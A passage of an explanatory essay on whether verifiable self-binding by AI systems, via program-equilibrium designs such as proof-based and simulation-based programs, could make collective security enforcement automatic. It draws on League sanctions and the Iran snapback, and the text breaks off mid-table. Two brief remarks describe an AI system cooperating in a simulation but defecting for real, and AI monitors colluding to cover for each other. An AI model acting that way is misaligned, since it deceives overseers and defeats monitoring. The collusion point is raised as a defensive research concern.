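# Whether verifiable self-binding by AI systems could make collective enforcement automatic

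## Collective security and the choice to hold back

Collective security is an arrangement in which every member of a group promises to act against any member that attacks another. Its well-known weakness is that when an attack comes, each member still has to decide whether to act, and each has reasons to wait or leave it to others. AI systems might be able to give up that decision in advance. Because an AI system is software, it could commit itself through code that others can inspect, on condition that they do the same, and it might then have no way to hold back later. It is an open question whether such commitments could make collective enforcement automatic, and whether that would make humans living among many AI systems safer.

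Under collective security, all member states promise to oppose any member that attacks another, so a state may have to act against its own friend, supplier or protector. An alliance, by contrast, unites some states against particular others. Immanuel Kant sketched a league of free states in 1795, the League of Nations made the first large attempt at collective security from 1920, and the United Nations took over the task in 1945. In 1960 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski listed the assumptions behind collective security: that members can agree on who the aggressor is, that all of them are equally committed to stopping it and equally free to join in, that their combined power is enough, and that an aggressor facing that power will back down or lose.

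Self-binding is meant to address the assumption that all members are equally committed. In game theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future actions so that others can rely on it. A signature alone restricts very little, since the signatory can go back on it. A conditional commitment applies if and only if a stated condition holds, for instance that the other members have made the same commitment. Verifiable self-binding means making a commitment that the agent cannot later drop and that others can check in advance. Governments are poor at both, because a new cabinet can reverse an old one's decisions and no foreign ministry can know in advance what another government will decide.

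### Why punishment is hard to promise

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a small model of the difficulty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same time, with no binding agreement between them. A player who cooperates pays 1 and thereby gives the other player 3. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs follow by addition (the row player's comes first):

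| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 0, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to defection. Promising to cooperate doesn't change any of these payoffs.

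Enforcing a peace among many states has the same structure. A member that helps loses trade, money or lives, while everyone benefits. Free-riding means enjoying that benefit while leaving others to bear the losses.

The order of events makes matters worse, because punishment comes after the harm is done. Suppose a guardian has threatened to punish an attacker. A successful attack gains the attacker 3, and the guardian loses 2 in trade and safety whether or not it then punishes. Punishing takes 5 from the attacker and another 1 from the guardian. If the guardian punishes, the attacker ends with 3 − 5 = −2 and the guardian with −2 − 1 = −3. If the guardian lets the attack pass, the attacker ends with 3 and the guardian with −2. Once the attack has happened, the guardian therefore lets it pass, because −2 is better than −3. The attacker can work this out beforehand, so it attacks.

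The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the attacker does not attack. The guardian plans to punish an attack, the attacker believes it and holds back, and neither would gain by changing plans alone, because the guardian never has to carry out the punishment. Game theorists discount this equilibrium because the guardian would not want to punish if an attack came. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every planned move would still be worth making when its turn arrived. The only one in this game is an attack followed by no punishment.

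Now suppose the guardian could remove its own option of letting the attack pass, and the attacker could see this before choosing. The attacker would get −2 from attacking and 0 from refraining, so it would refrain. The guardian would end with 0 instead of −2 and would never have to carry out the punishment. This works only if the commitment is both irrevocable and visible. A guardian that can still back out has added nothing to its threat. If it binds itself in secret, it deters nobody and then has to carry out a punishment that a visible commitment would have made unnecessary.

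The more the attacker doubts that the guardian will punish an attack, the more attractive attacking becomes. If the attacker expects punishment with probability *p*, an attack is worth 3 − 5*p* on average, which is negative only when *p* exceeds 0.6. A guardian whom the attacker expects to act half the time therefore deters the attack no better than one who made no threat.

Repeated interaction between states, the usual reply to this problem, gives collective security only weak support. A guardian that lets one attack pass may invite another, so punishing now is worthwhile if it expects to lose more than 1 from the next attack. In theory, repeated play can sustain cooperation if the players care enough about the future and can see what the others did. But attacks serious enough to test the pact are rare, so guardians have few chances to build a reputation for punishing. The punisher also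 bears the whole burden of deterrence that protects every member.

That last difficulty is called second-order free-riding. A second-order free-rider keeps the rule but leaves others to punish those who break it. Suppose one of ten members has attacked. If the other nine all punish it, each avoids a later loss of 4. Taking part lowers a member's payoff by 1 and supplies one-ninth of the effect, so each comes out 3 ahead if all nine join in. But a member's own share of the punishment saves it only 4/9, or about 0.44, which is less than the 1 it gives up, so each does better by staying out, whatever the rest do. Nine states that all want the aggressor punished can therefore leave it unpunished. They could agree to punish shirkers as well, but that would also lower the punishers' payoffs, so each would again be tempted to leave it to others.

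### Article 16 and the sanctions on Italy

The League's founders tried to make enforcement automatic. Members agreed to take their disputes to arbitration or to the League's Council, a small body with the great powers at its centre, and not to go to war until three months after the result. Under Article 16 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, a member that went to war anyway "shall ipso facto be deemed to have committed an act of war" against all the others (*ipso facto* means "by that very fact"), according to the annotated text in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. The others agreed to cut off all trade, finance and personal dealings with it immediately. They also agreed to support one another to limit the losses from these measures, which was a sensible answer to free-riding. The Council could only recommend what armed forces each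 member should contribute.

The League's members soon limited what an act of war would trigger. On 4 October 1921 the Assembly, in which every member had a vote, adopted resolutions on how to apply the article. *Economic Sanctions*, a 1935 newspaper reprint on Papers Past, gives their full text. Under the third resolution, the aggressor's action did not by itself create a state of war but only entitled the other members to declare one. The fourth made it the "duty of each member of the League to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred. The Council would give its opinion, recommend a starting date and draw up a plan of measures once a case arose, and some states might be allowed to postpone their part.

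The obligation formally stayed strict, since a member that recognised a breach would break the treaty if it neglected its duties. But a member that preferred to stay out could conclude that no breach had occurred, and no one could overrule it. The resolutions thus restored the choice that Article 16 had removed. The Assembly also proposed an amendment under which the Council would give an opinion on each alleged breach, without counting the votes of the states at war, but the amendment never came into force.

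Sovereignty was the reason for this caution. A writer in The Spectator (1935), defending the system five weeks before it faced its main test, stressed that governments would be given full means of reaching a decision but that they would choose whether to act. The writer also warned that one or two states might impose sanctions and then be "left in the lurch by their colleagues", and proposed that some sixty states recall their heads of mission at the same time to show who was prepared to act. This is a weak test of resolve, because recalling an ambassador is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a market, and a government could do the first and still refuse the second. By then the members had also loosened their obligation to help. In a note to Germany from the Locarno conference of 1925, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Poland read Article 16 as requiring resistance only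 so far as a member's military situation and geography allowed.

There was one serious attempt to take the judgement out of the members' hands. The Geneva Protocol of 1924, a proposal by the British and French prime ministers, Ramsay MacDonald and Édouard Herriot, made arbitration of disputes compulsory and used it to identify the aggressor. A state that refused the procedure, or went to war without using it, was the aggressor. The test was ingenious because it replaced a quarrel over who had started the fighting, and with what justification, by a question with a fairly plain answer: did this state submit its case or not? All 47 member states in the Assembly gave the Protocol preliminary approval on 2 October 1924. A new British government under Stanley Baldwin then declined to ratify it, partly for fear that enforcing sanctions would bring Britain into conflict with the United States, and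 the Protocol lapsed. Even in force it would have left the punishing to Article 16. (Later legal definitions of aggression tried to settle the same question by listing prohibited acts.)

The lack of a quick test mattered in Manchuria. Japan's campaign there began on 18 September 1931. The League sent a commission of inquiry, and the Assembly did not find against Japan until 24 February 1933, seventeen months later. According to the US State Department's notes, only Japan voted against the finding, and its vote did not count. The members then refused to recognise the new regime in Manchuria but imposed no sanctions. Japan gave notice of its withdrawal from the League the following month.

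Nothing of the kind slowed the League when Italy invaded Ethiopia (often called Abyssinia in Europe) on 3 October 1935. On 7 October the members of the Council found that Italy had violated the Covenant, and economic sanctions took effect six weeks later, on 18 November. Members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods, and they banned exports of certain raw materials to it. The ban did not cover coal, steel or oil, so Italy's army still had fuel, and the Suez Canal stayed open to Italian troopships. Article 16 had called for members to cut off *all* trade immediately.

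League members had several reasons to leave oil out of the sanctions. The United States, the largest producer, was outside the League, so American firms might have taken over any sales that members gave up. Mussolini had signalled that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war, and Britain would have had to do most of the fighting at sea. Britain and France also wanted Italy on their side against Germany, and in December 1935 the press exposed a plan by their foreign ministers to offer Italy a large part of Ethiopia in return for peace. The League's committees discussed an oil embargo into the spring without adopting one. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July.

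The League could act quickly when enforcement required little of its members. The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, and the Council expelled it on 14 December, the only expulsion in the League's history. The expulsion clause covered any member that violated the Covenant, so the Council could in principle have used it against members that shirked sanctions, but it never did.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

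A more recent mechanism, the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran, came closer to automatic enforcement. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United Nations Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231*, which set out how the Council's own sanctions would be lifted and how they could be restored. Although the snapback dealt with breaches of a nuclear deal rather than armed attacks, it is a useful precedent because, once triggered, it would restore the sanctions unless the Council voted to stop it.

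The UN Security Council ordinarily imposes sanctions by a vote, which any of its five permanent members can veto. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of *Resolution 2231 (2015)* reversed the effect of the veto for sanctions lifted under the Iran nuclear deal. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted, and if no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless such a resolution passed, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

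The United States was the first to try to use the clause, in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the remaining parties and the Council's president replied that a state outside the deal had no right to use the clause. Washington announced that the sanctions were back. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote that the matter was too uncertain for him to proceed, and the attempt failed.

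France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their own notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions relief, and the United Nations' *Non-Proliferation* (2025) lists four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later China and Russia proposed a draft that would have allowed more time, and the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* (2025) gives the same count for that vote. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT, as Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025) noted. Sources therefore differ on the date. The Congressional Research Service gives 27 September, while Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports the European position as 28 September.

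Russia raised its objections before the notice went out. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, argued that a state must first exhaust the deal's own dispute procedure, which runs through a joint commission, ministers and an advisory board. He said that procedure had never specified how it starts or which days count towards its deadlines. He also argued that the three European states had forfeited the right to use the clause by failing to lift their own sanctions in October 2023 as agreed. The Europeans held that they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. The text alone favours them, since paragraph 11 requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance, while paragraph 10 encourages use of the deal's procedures but does not require it. But the deal is annexed to the resolution, and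 Russia treats the deal's conditions as part of the clause. On 18 October 2025, the day the resolution would have expired without a snapback, China, Iran and Russia wrote to the Council that the resolution had expired and that the sanctions had ended.

Council members then split over whether the rule was in force at all. The Council's committee on the Iran sanctions decides by consensus. According to *Iran* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, the committee held no meetings in its first nine months. It handled 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and each time China and Russia apparently wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound. The committee approved none of the eight experts the UN proposed to monitor violations. The dispute also spread to business unrelated to Iran. By August 2026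 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who should chair its committees, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate of the expert panel on UN sanctions against Iran, which had eleven votes in favour. The panel had existed only on paper for a year because appointments to it needed consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the sanctions themselves were still in effect and that a monitoring team of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States could replace the panel, following the model used after the North Korea panel ended in 2024. The American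 delegation said it would turn to getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

The snapback removed a vote that Russia and China would otherwise have blocked, but people still had to judge whether a notice was valid, and UN officials reached different answers in 2020 and 2025. Each state also still had to apply the sanctions itself, including Russia and China, which regard them as void. Polyanskiy also pointed out in his letter that the resolution contains no procedure for lifting the sanctions a second time, so the clause could start enforcement but not end it.

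### Which failures self-binding could address

Four causes recur in these cases: hesitation over the facts, free-riding, conflicting interests and lack of strength. They need different remedies, and self-binding fully addresses only one of the four.

Verifiable self-binding is best suited to preventing free-riding. The League left oil off its list of sanctions against Italy in 1935 partly because each member could avoid the burden by backing out at the last moment, and could expect others to do the same. If members had already given up the power to exempt themselves, they would not have been tempted to back out, and each could have relied on the rest. But a pact binds only its members, so no commitment within the League could have kept American oil from reaching Italy.

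A pact can reduce hesitation over the facts, but only in part. It can fix in advance which test decides and who applies it, as the Geneva Protocol tried to do, so that members cannot use delay as an excuse. But it cannot improve the evidence, and a member that has bound itself to a poor test will carry out the test's errors with no chance to reconsider. Agreement on the facts is also not always enough. Inspectors verified from 2019 that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and Russia's letter does not deny it, but Polyanskiy called the Iranian steps a lawful answer to the American withdrawal. Better observation would not settle that dispute, because it is about what the rule means.

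Whether binding helps when interests conflict depends largely on when the conflict arises. A state that already expects to side with the likely aggressor will not join, or will join only with exceptions written in. Binding helps more when interests shift after states have joined. Britain and France accepted Article 16 before they needed Mussolini against Hitler, and China and Russia voted for the snapback in 2015. A commitment that none of them could drop would have held after their interests changed. But governments' strongest reason to refuse such a commitment is that it would bind them even when they most wanted to abandon it. An AI system's developers or owners would have the same reason to refuse on its behalf.

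Self-binding can do little about a lack of strength. In the earlier example, it raises *p*, the probability of punishment, but leaves the size of the punishment at 5. If the members together could impose a loss of only 2, even certain punishment would not deter an attacker that gains 3. A smaller force that is certain to respond can still deter better than a larger one that might not. For example, a certain loss of 4 outweighs a loss of 6 that the attacker thinks has a 50% chance of happening.

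### The steps of an automatic pact

A pact is a set of agents that have bound themselves to enforce the same rule together. It has to complete six steps to respond to an attack without a new decision by its members. If there is a gap at any step, the members have to decide whether to enforce the rule.

1. Write. The members need a rule exact enough to carry out, and able to depend on what the others have committed to. For two programs that can read each other, the theory of program equilibrium offers a way to do this.
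2. Join. Enough agents must adopt the rule, including those whose absence would let an attacker escape its effects, as the United States' absence did in 1935.
3. Bind. Each member gives up the power to drop the rule or to excuse itself from it. League members kept both: the resolutions of 1921 let them judge breaches for themselves, and Article 1 of the Covenant let them leave on two years' notice.
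4. Inspect. The others check the commitment before they rely on it. In 1920 no government could have examined Britain and learned what it would do about oil fifteen years later.
5. Trigger. Some procedure establishes that an attack has happened, and the members accept its result as settled. In Iran's case a single notice was enough to start the clock, but the parties never agreed on who could rule on the notice.
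6. Act. The members impose the penalty with means that they actually control, and stop when the reason for it has gone.

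## How two programs that read each other can cooperate

An automatic pact first needs a rule under which each member acts because the others will. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two members shows how this can work. Here "cooperate" means taking part in enforcement and "defect" means staying out. Players who choose for themselves both stay out and get 0 each. If they hand the choice to programs that can read each other, both can take part and get 2 each, and neither has a reason to withdraw.

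In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. The players may be companies, governments or AI systems. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program, so it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described such games in the 1980s, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the equilibrium in 2004.

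In the ordinary game, a player gains by switching to defection because the other player's choice stays the same. In a program game, switching changes the text that the other program reads, so the other program may act differently too. This can remove the gain from defecting, provided that each program reads the code the other player will actually run, as the theory assumes.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

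The oldest design compares texts:

```
exact_copy(other):
    if the text of other is identical to the text of exact_copy:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 0. Submitting this program is therefore the best reply to it, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The program must reproduce its own text to make the comparison, and programmers have long known how to write programs that do this.

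Tennenholtz used programs of this type to prove a much more general result, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Players can sustain any payoffs that they could reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0. One player could therefore always cooperate and the other cooperate only 60% of the time, with both programs defecting if either text differs from the agreed one. On average, the first player would get 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and the second 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. Both get more than 0, so the agreement is stable, although it is unequal.

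The weakness of the exact-copy program is that it defects against any program that differs from it at all. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on these games at Carnegie Mellon University, gives two examples in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). One author might leave an extra space, or might write "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate", which has the same meaning in a different order. In either case both programs defect, although both authors wanted to cooperate.

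A list of acceptable texts helps a little. But Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) objected in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that somebody has to decide which programs belong on the list, and the programs themselves play no part in that decision. They also expected a population of exact-copy programs to split into warring cliques. Looser textual tests can be fooled. Oesterheld recalled that in an early tournament many entrants checked whether the opponent's text contained a particular word, and that the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

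This objection is serious for a pact but not always fatal, because the members could agree on one program text and all install it. They would then have to install every correction at the same moment, since a member that fixed a bug a day early would look like a defector to the rest.

### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program would look at what the other program does and ignore how its author wrote it. One way is to search for a mathematical proof:

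```
proof_based(other, k):
    search all proofs of up to k characters
    if one proves "other cooperates with proof_based":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Barasz and colleagues named this design FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The proofs use a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules that lets a computer check each line. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, because one can encode any statement about what a program does as a statement about numbers.

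The proof-based program cooperates with a program that always cooperates if *k* is large enough to allow a proof that the other program will cooperate, which is easy to find. It defects against a program that always defects because no such proof exists.

No opponent can exploit the proof-based program by defecting while it cooperates. The program cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and if the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. A member that installs the program therefore never ends up with −1, whatever opponent it faces. The League's members had no such guarantee, since a government that imposed sanctions first could only hope that the others would follow.

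The outcome is much less obvious when the program meets itself. Each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. The search therefore seems to need an endless chain, a proof that the other proves that the first proves, and so on. No proof of limited length could contain such a chain, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, who discussed the question in small groups for about five minutes. Around 95% predicted defection.

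They were wrong, because both programs cooperate when *k* is large enough. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove the sentence "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for a particular statement *P*, it can also prove *P* itself. A consistent system cannot prove that sentence for every statement, although it may sound as if it should be able to. When it can prove the sentence for a particular *P*, the proof relies on something specific to *P*.

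Here *P* is the statement that both programs cooperate, and the special information comes from their code. If a short enough proof of *P* exists, both programs find it, and finding it makes them cooperate. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true, and the system can establish this by analysing the code. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence *L* that reads: "If *L* is provable, then both programs cooperate." A standard result in logic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
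2. Suppose that *L* is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the system can also prove that *L* is provable. Combining this with *L* itself, the system proves that both programs cooperate.
3. If the system proves that both programs cooperate, they find the proof and do so.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together establish that if *L* is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what *L* states, so the argument has proved *L*.
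5. Since *L* is now both proved and provable, it follows that both programs cooperate.

These steps form the finite proof that each program was searching for. Neither program has to follow the other's reasoning through endless layers, because the self-referring sentence replaces that whole chain.

The two programs need not be identical, so an extra space in one of them doesn't prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues applied the argument to two different versions of the program, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem again shows that such a proof exists. Their result holds even when the programs are written in different languages or, within limits, use different formal systems.

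The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program must stop searching at some point. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the theorem to proofs of limited length. Two programs still cooperate if both their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The threshold depends on the formal system, and the theorem guarantees only that one exists.

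Computing time is a greater obstacle. A program that searches for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't require such a naive search. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This answer is good for programs whose designers expect them to meet each other's designs, but weaker for programs that meet unfamiliar ones.

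### What to prove, and what to do without a proof

The default action matters a great deal, but in the opposite direction from what most people would expect. Critch and colleagues also studied the mirror image of DUPOC, called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD never defects against a program that would have cooperated with it, yet two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. The reasoning is the same as for DUPOC, with the two actions exchanged. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

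The test that members of a pact apply to each other tends to fulfill itself, so the choice of test determines whether they enforce. When capable programs enforce only on proof that the others will, they all find that proof and enforce. A pact whose members enforce unless they can prove that the others will shirk sounds more generous, but capable programs in it will each prove that the others will shirk, and none will enforce.

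CUPOD also does badly when its search is too short. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that, whereas with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects. The proof-based program fails more safely because it defects if its search ends too early, so its payoff is at least 0.

Some conditions that seem sensible turn out to be useless. Critch and colleagues proposed a program that defects if it can prove "if this program cooperates, the other defects". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved that it does not. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the condition, which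 would make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against every program if its proof search is long enough. Critch and colleagues had classed the example as easy, which suggests that people who write such rules should not trust their own reading of them.

The reverse condition works well. A program that cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, so does the other" also cooperates with its copies. When it faces a copy, both halves of that sentence describe the same program doing the same thing. Critch and colleagues proved that this program also cooperates with DUPOC and that no opponent can exploit it. It is also the closest of these designs to an ordinary conditional promise.

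Barasz and colleagues saw one fault in the proof-based program. It cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, when it could defect against them and get 3 instead of 2. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

Exploiting unconditional cooperators may not be an improvement, but PrudentBot's second demand also penalises second-order free-riders, because it withholds cooperation from any program that would cooperate with a defector. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would make it harder for defectors to survive, but they leave the population dynamics for further study.

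The second demand is harder to verify. Proving that a proof-based program would defect against a defector requires proving that its search would fail, which can be much harder than proving that a search would succeed. Barasz and colleagues solved this by letting PrudentBot use a stronger formal system for the second proof, with no limit on length. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that limits proof length. Whether it cooperates with its own copies depends on how long proofs of failure must be, which is an unsolved problem. If they exceed the limit, two copies defect against each other.

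### Running the other program

Proofs require code that one can reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which is what most current AI systems are. Running such a program is far easier than analysing it, so one might simply run the opponent and copy what it does. When two programs of this kind meet, however, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and the process never ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired this with a small dose of chance:

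```
simulation_based(other, e):
    with probability e:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run other with simulation_based as its opponent
        copy its action
```

Each run now has a probability *e* of ending the process. If *e* is 0.1, the chain has ten runs on average, and the chance of more than a hundred is about 1 in 40,000. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies that action, and so on back to the first, so two such programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the design to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

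The simulation-based program is stable only if *e* is not too large. Against an opponent that always defects, it cooperates with probability *e*, which gives the opponent 3, and otherwise copies the defection, which gives the opponent 0. The defector therefore gets 3*e* on average. An opponent that always cooperates gets 2, because the simulation-based program cooperates whether or not it runs the simulation. Cooperation is therefore the better reply when *e* is below 2/3.

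Occasional defection also lowers the opponent's payoff. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the simulation-based program cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. The opponent gains 3 when the program cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, so its average payoff is 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*q*. As long as *e* is below 2/3, this rises with *q*, so the opponent does best by cooperating every time. With *e* at 0.1, full cooperation yields 2, cooperating 95% of the time yields about 1.92, and constant defection yields 0.3.

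The simulation-based program is simpler than the proof-based one, but it does slightly worse against a program that always defects, getting −*e* on average instead of 0. Lowering *e* can make this loss as small as desired, but the simulations then take longer. An *e* of 0.01 means a hundred runs on average.

The calculation also assumes that the opponent acts the same way in a simulation as in the real encounter. In a program game it must, because it receives the same input both times. In practice, an AI system that recognised a simulation could cooperate there, then defect in the real encounter and receive a payoff of 3.

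### Do the different designs work together?

The members of a pact don't have to agree on which of these designs to use, let alone on an exact text. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other and that the pair is an equilibrium for any *e* above 0 and up to 2/3.

His proof needs only two facts, which follow from the code. If it is provable that the simulation-based program cooperates, the proof-based program cooperates. If the proof-based program cooperates, the simulation-based program does too, because it either cooperates at once or copies the other's move. Together they imply that if the simulation-based program's cooperation is provable, it cooperates. That is the condition for Löb's theorem, so a proof of its cooperation exists, the proof-based program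 finds it, and both cooperate.

PrudentBot joins this group of cooperating programs only if its author lets it accept less than certain punishment of defectors. The simulation-based program cooperates with a constant defector a fraction *e* of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires certain punishment does not cooperate with it. With *e* at 0.1, PrudentBot has to accept a 90% chance of punishment. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the others.

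This is probably the theory's most encouraging result for a pact. Developers in different countries, who share neither code nor methods, could write conditional commitments separately and still have them work together. However, the proofs cover only pairs of programs, and a program that simulates its opponents faces additional problems when there are several.

### Machine-checked results and simulated populations

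Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, following definitions and an overall design by the human researchers. The researchers' interest is partly defensive, since AI systems assigned to check one another could cooperate by covering up for each other. The same mathematics applies whether or not the cooperation is welcome.

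They also settled what happens when DUPOC meets its mirror image, CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they could not use the obvious argument from symmetry, because swapping the two actions in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker.

Duclaux and colleagues designed a formal system in which it does. Its axioms state that one action is the number 0 and the other is the number 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two names throughout a proof therefore yields another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions when they play each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1, whatever the limit on proof length.

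To see which programs players might end up with, the researchers then assembled a library of eight. Besides DUPOC and CUPOD it contains one program that always cooperates, one that always defects, and four that decide by simulating the opponent. One of the four, TitForTatBot, runs its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the result. The payoffs are the same 2, 0, 3 and −1 used here. The equilibria fall into three groups:

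| Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff to each player | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | DUPOC, alone or mixed with the unconditional cooperator, TitForTatBot or both |
| 11/18 (about 61%) | 1.5 | A mixture of the unconditional cooperator and two of the simulators |
| 0 | 0 | The unconditional defector, alone or mixed with one of the simulators |

DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players use it with a probability of at least 1/9. Defectors can exploit a population of unconditional cooperators, and one of the simulators can exploit TitForTatBot, but no program in the library earns more against DUPOC than DUPOC itself does. A modest share of programs that require proof of cooperation therefore protects programs that cooperate more readily.

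An equilibrium is stable once players reach it, but they might not reach it, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated how a population of programs might change over time. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 simulated populations, each starting from a random mixture, reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. In 955 of them, the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot both survived too.

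The result holds up fairly well when the setup changes. When the researchers added two hostile programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one particular proof-based program that it recognises by its text, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings in the library depend on the unsolved problem about certificates of failure. Under the opposite assumption about those outcomes, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. However, the researchers chose the library, and six of its eight programs are conditional, so conditional programs together made up a substantial share of nearly every random starting mixture. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about a world in which almost nobody has yet submitted a conditional program.

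Letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains a program equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating, so it can't do better than always defecting too. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that any combination of fixed actions that is an equilibrium of the original game is still one when the players submit programs.

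This equilibrium is fragile, however. A player that switches from a constant defector to the proof-based program still gets 0 against another constant defector, so it loses nothing except computing time, which the model ignores. Once the other player also switches, both get 2.

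## A pact of many members

In a pact of two, a member that defects faces only one punisher, which knows who defected. In a larger pact, several members may have to punish together before the penalty outweighs the gain from defecting, and each has to work out who broke the rule first.

### Who defected first?

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players a payoff of 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 acts as a kind of police officer who can do nothing, punish player 2 by moving 3 from player 2 to player 3, or punish player 3 by moving 3 the other way. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 3 + 3 = 6.

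A defection by player 2 gains it 5, because it gives up the 3 that its own cooperation brought it and takes 8 instead. What it ends up with depends on the other two:

| Player 1 | Player 3 | Player 2's payoff after defecting |
|---|---|---|
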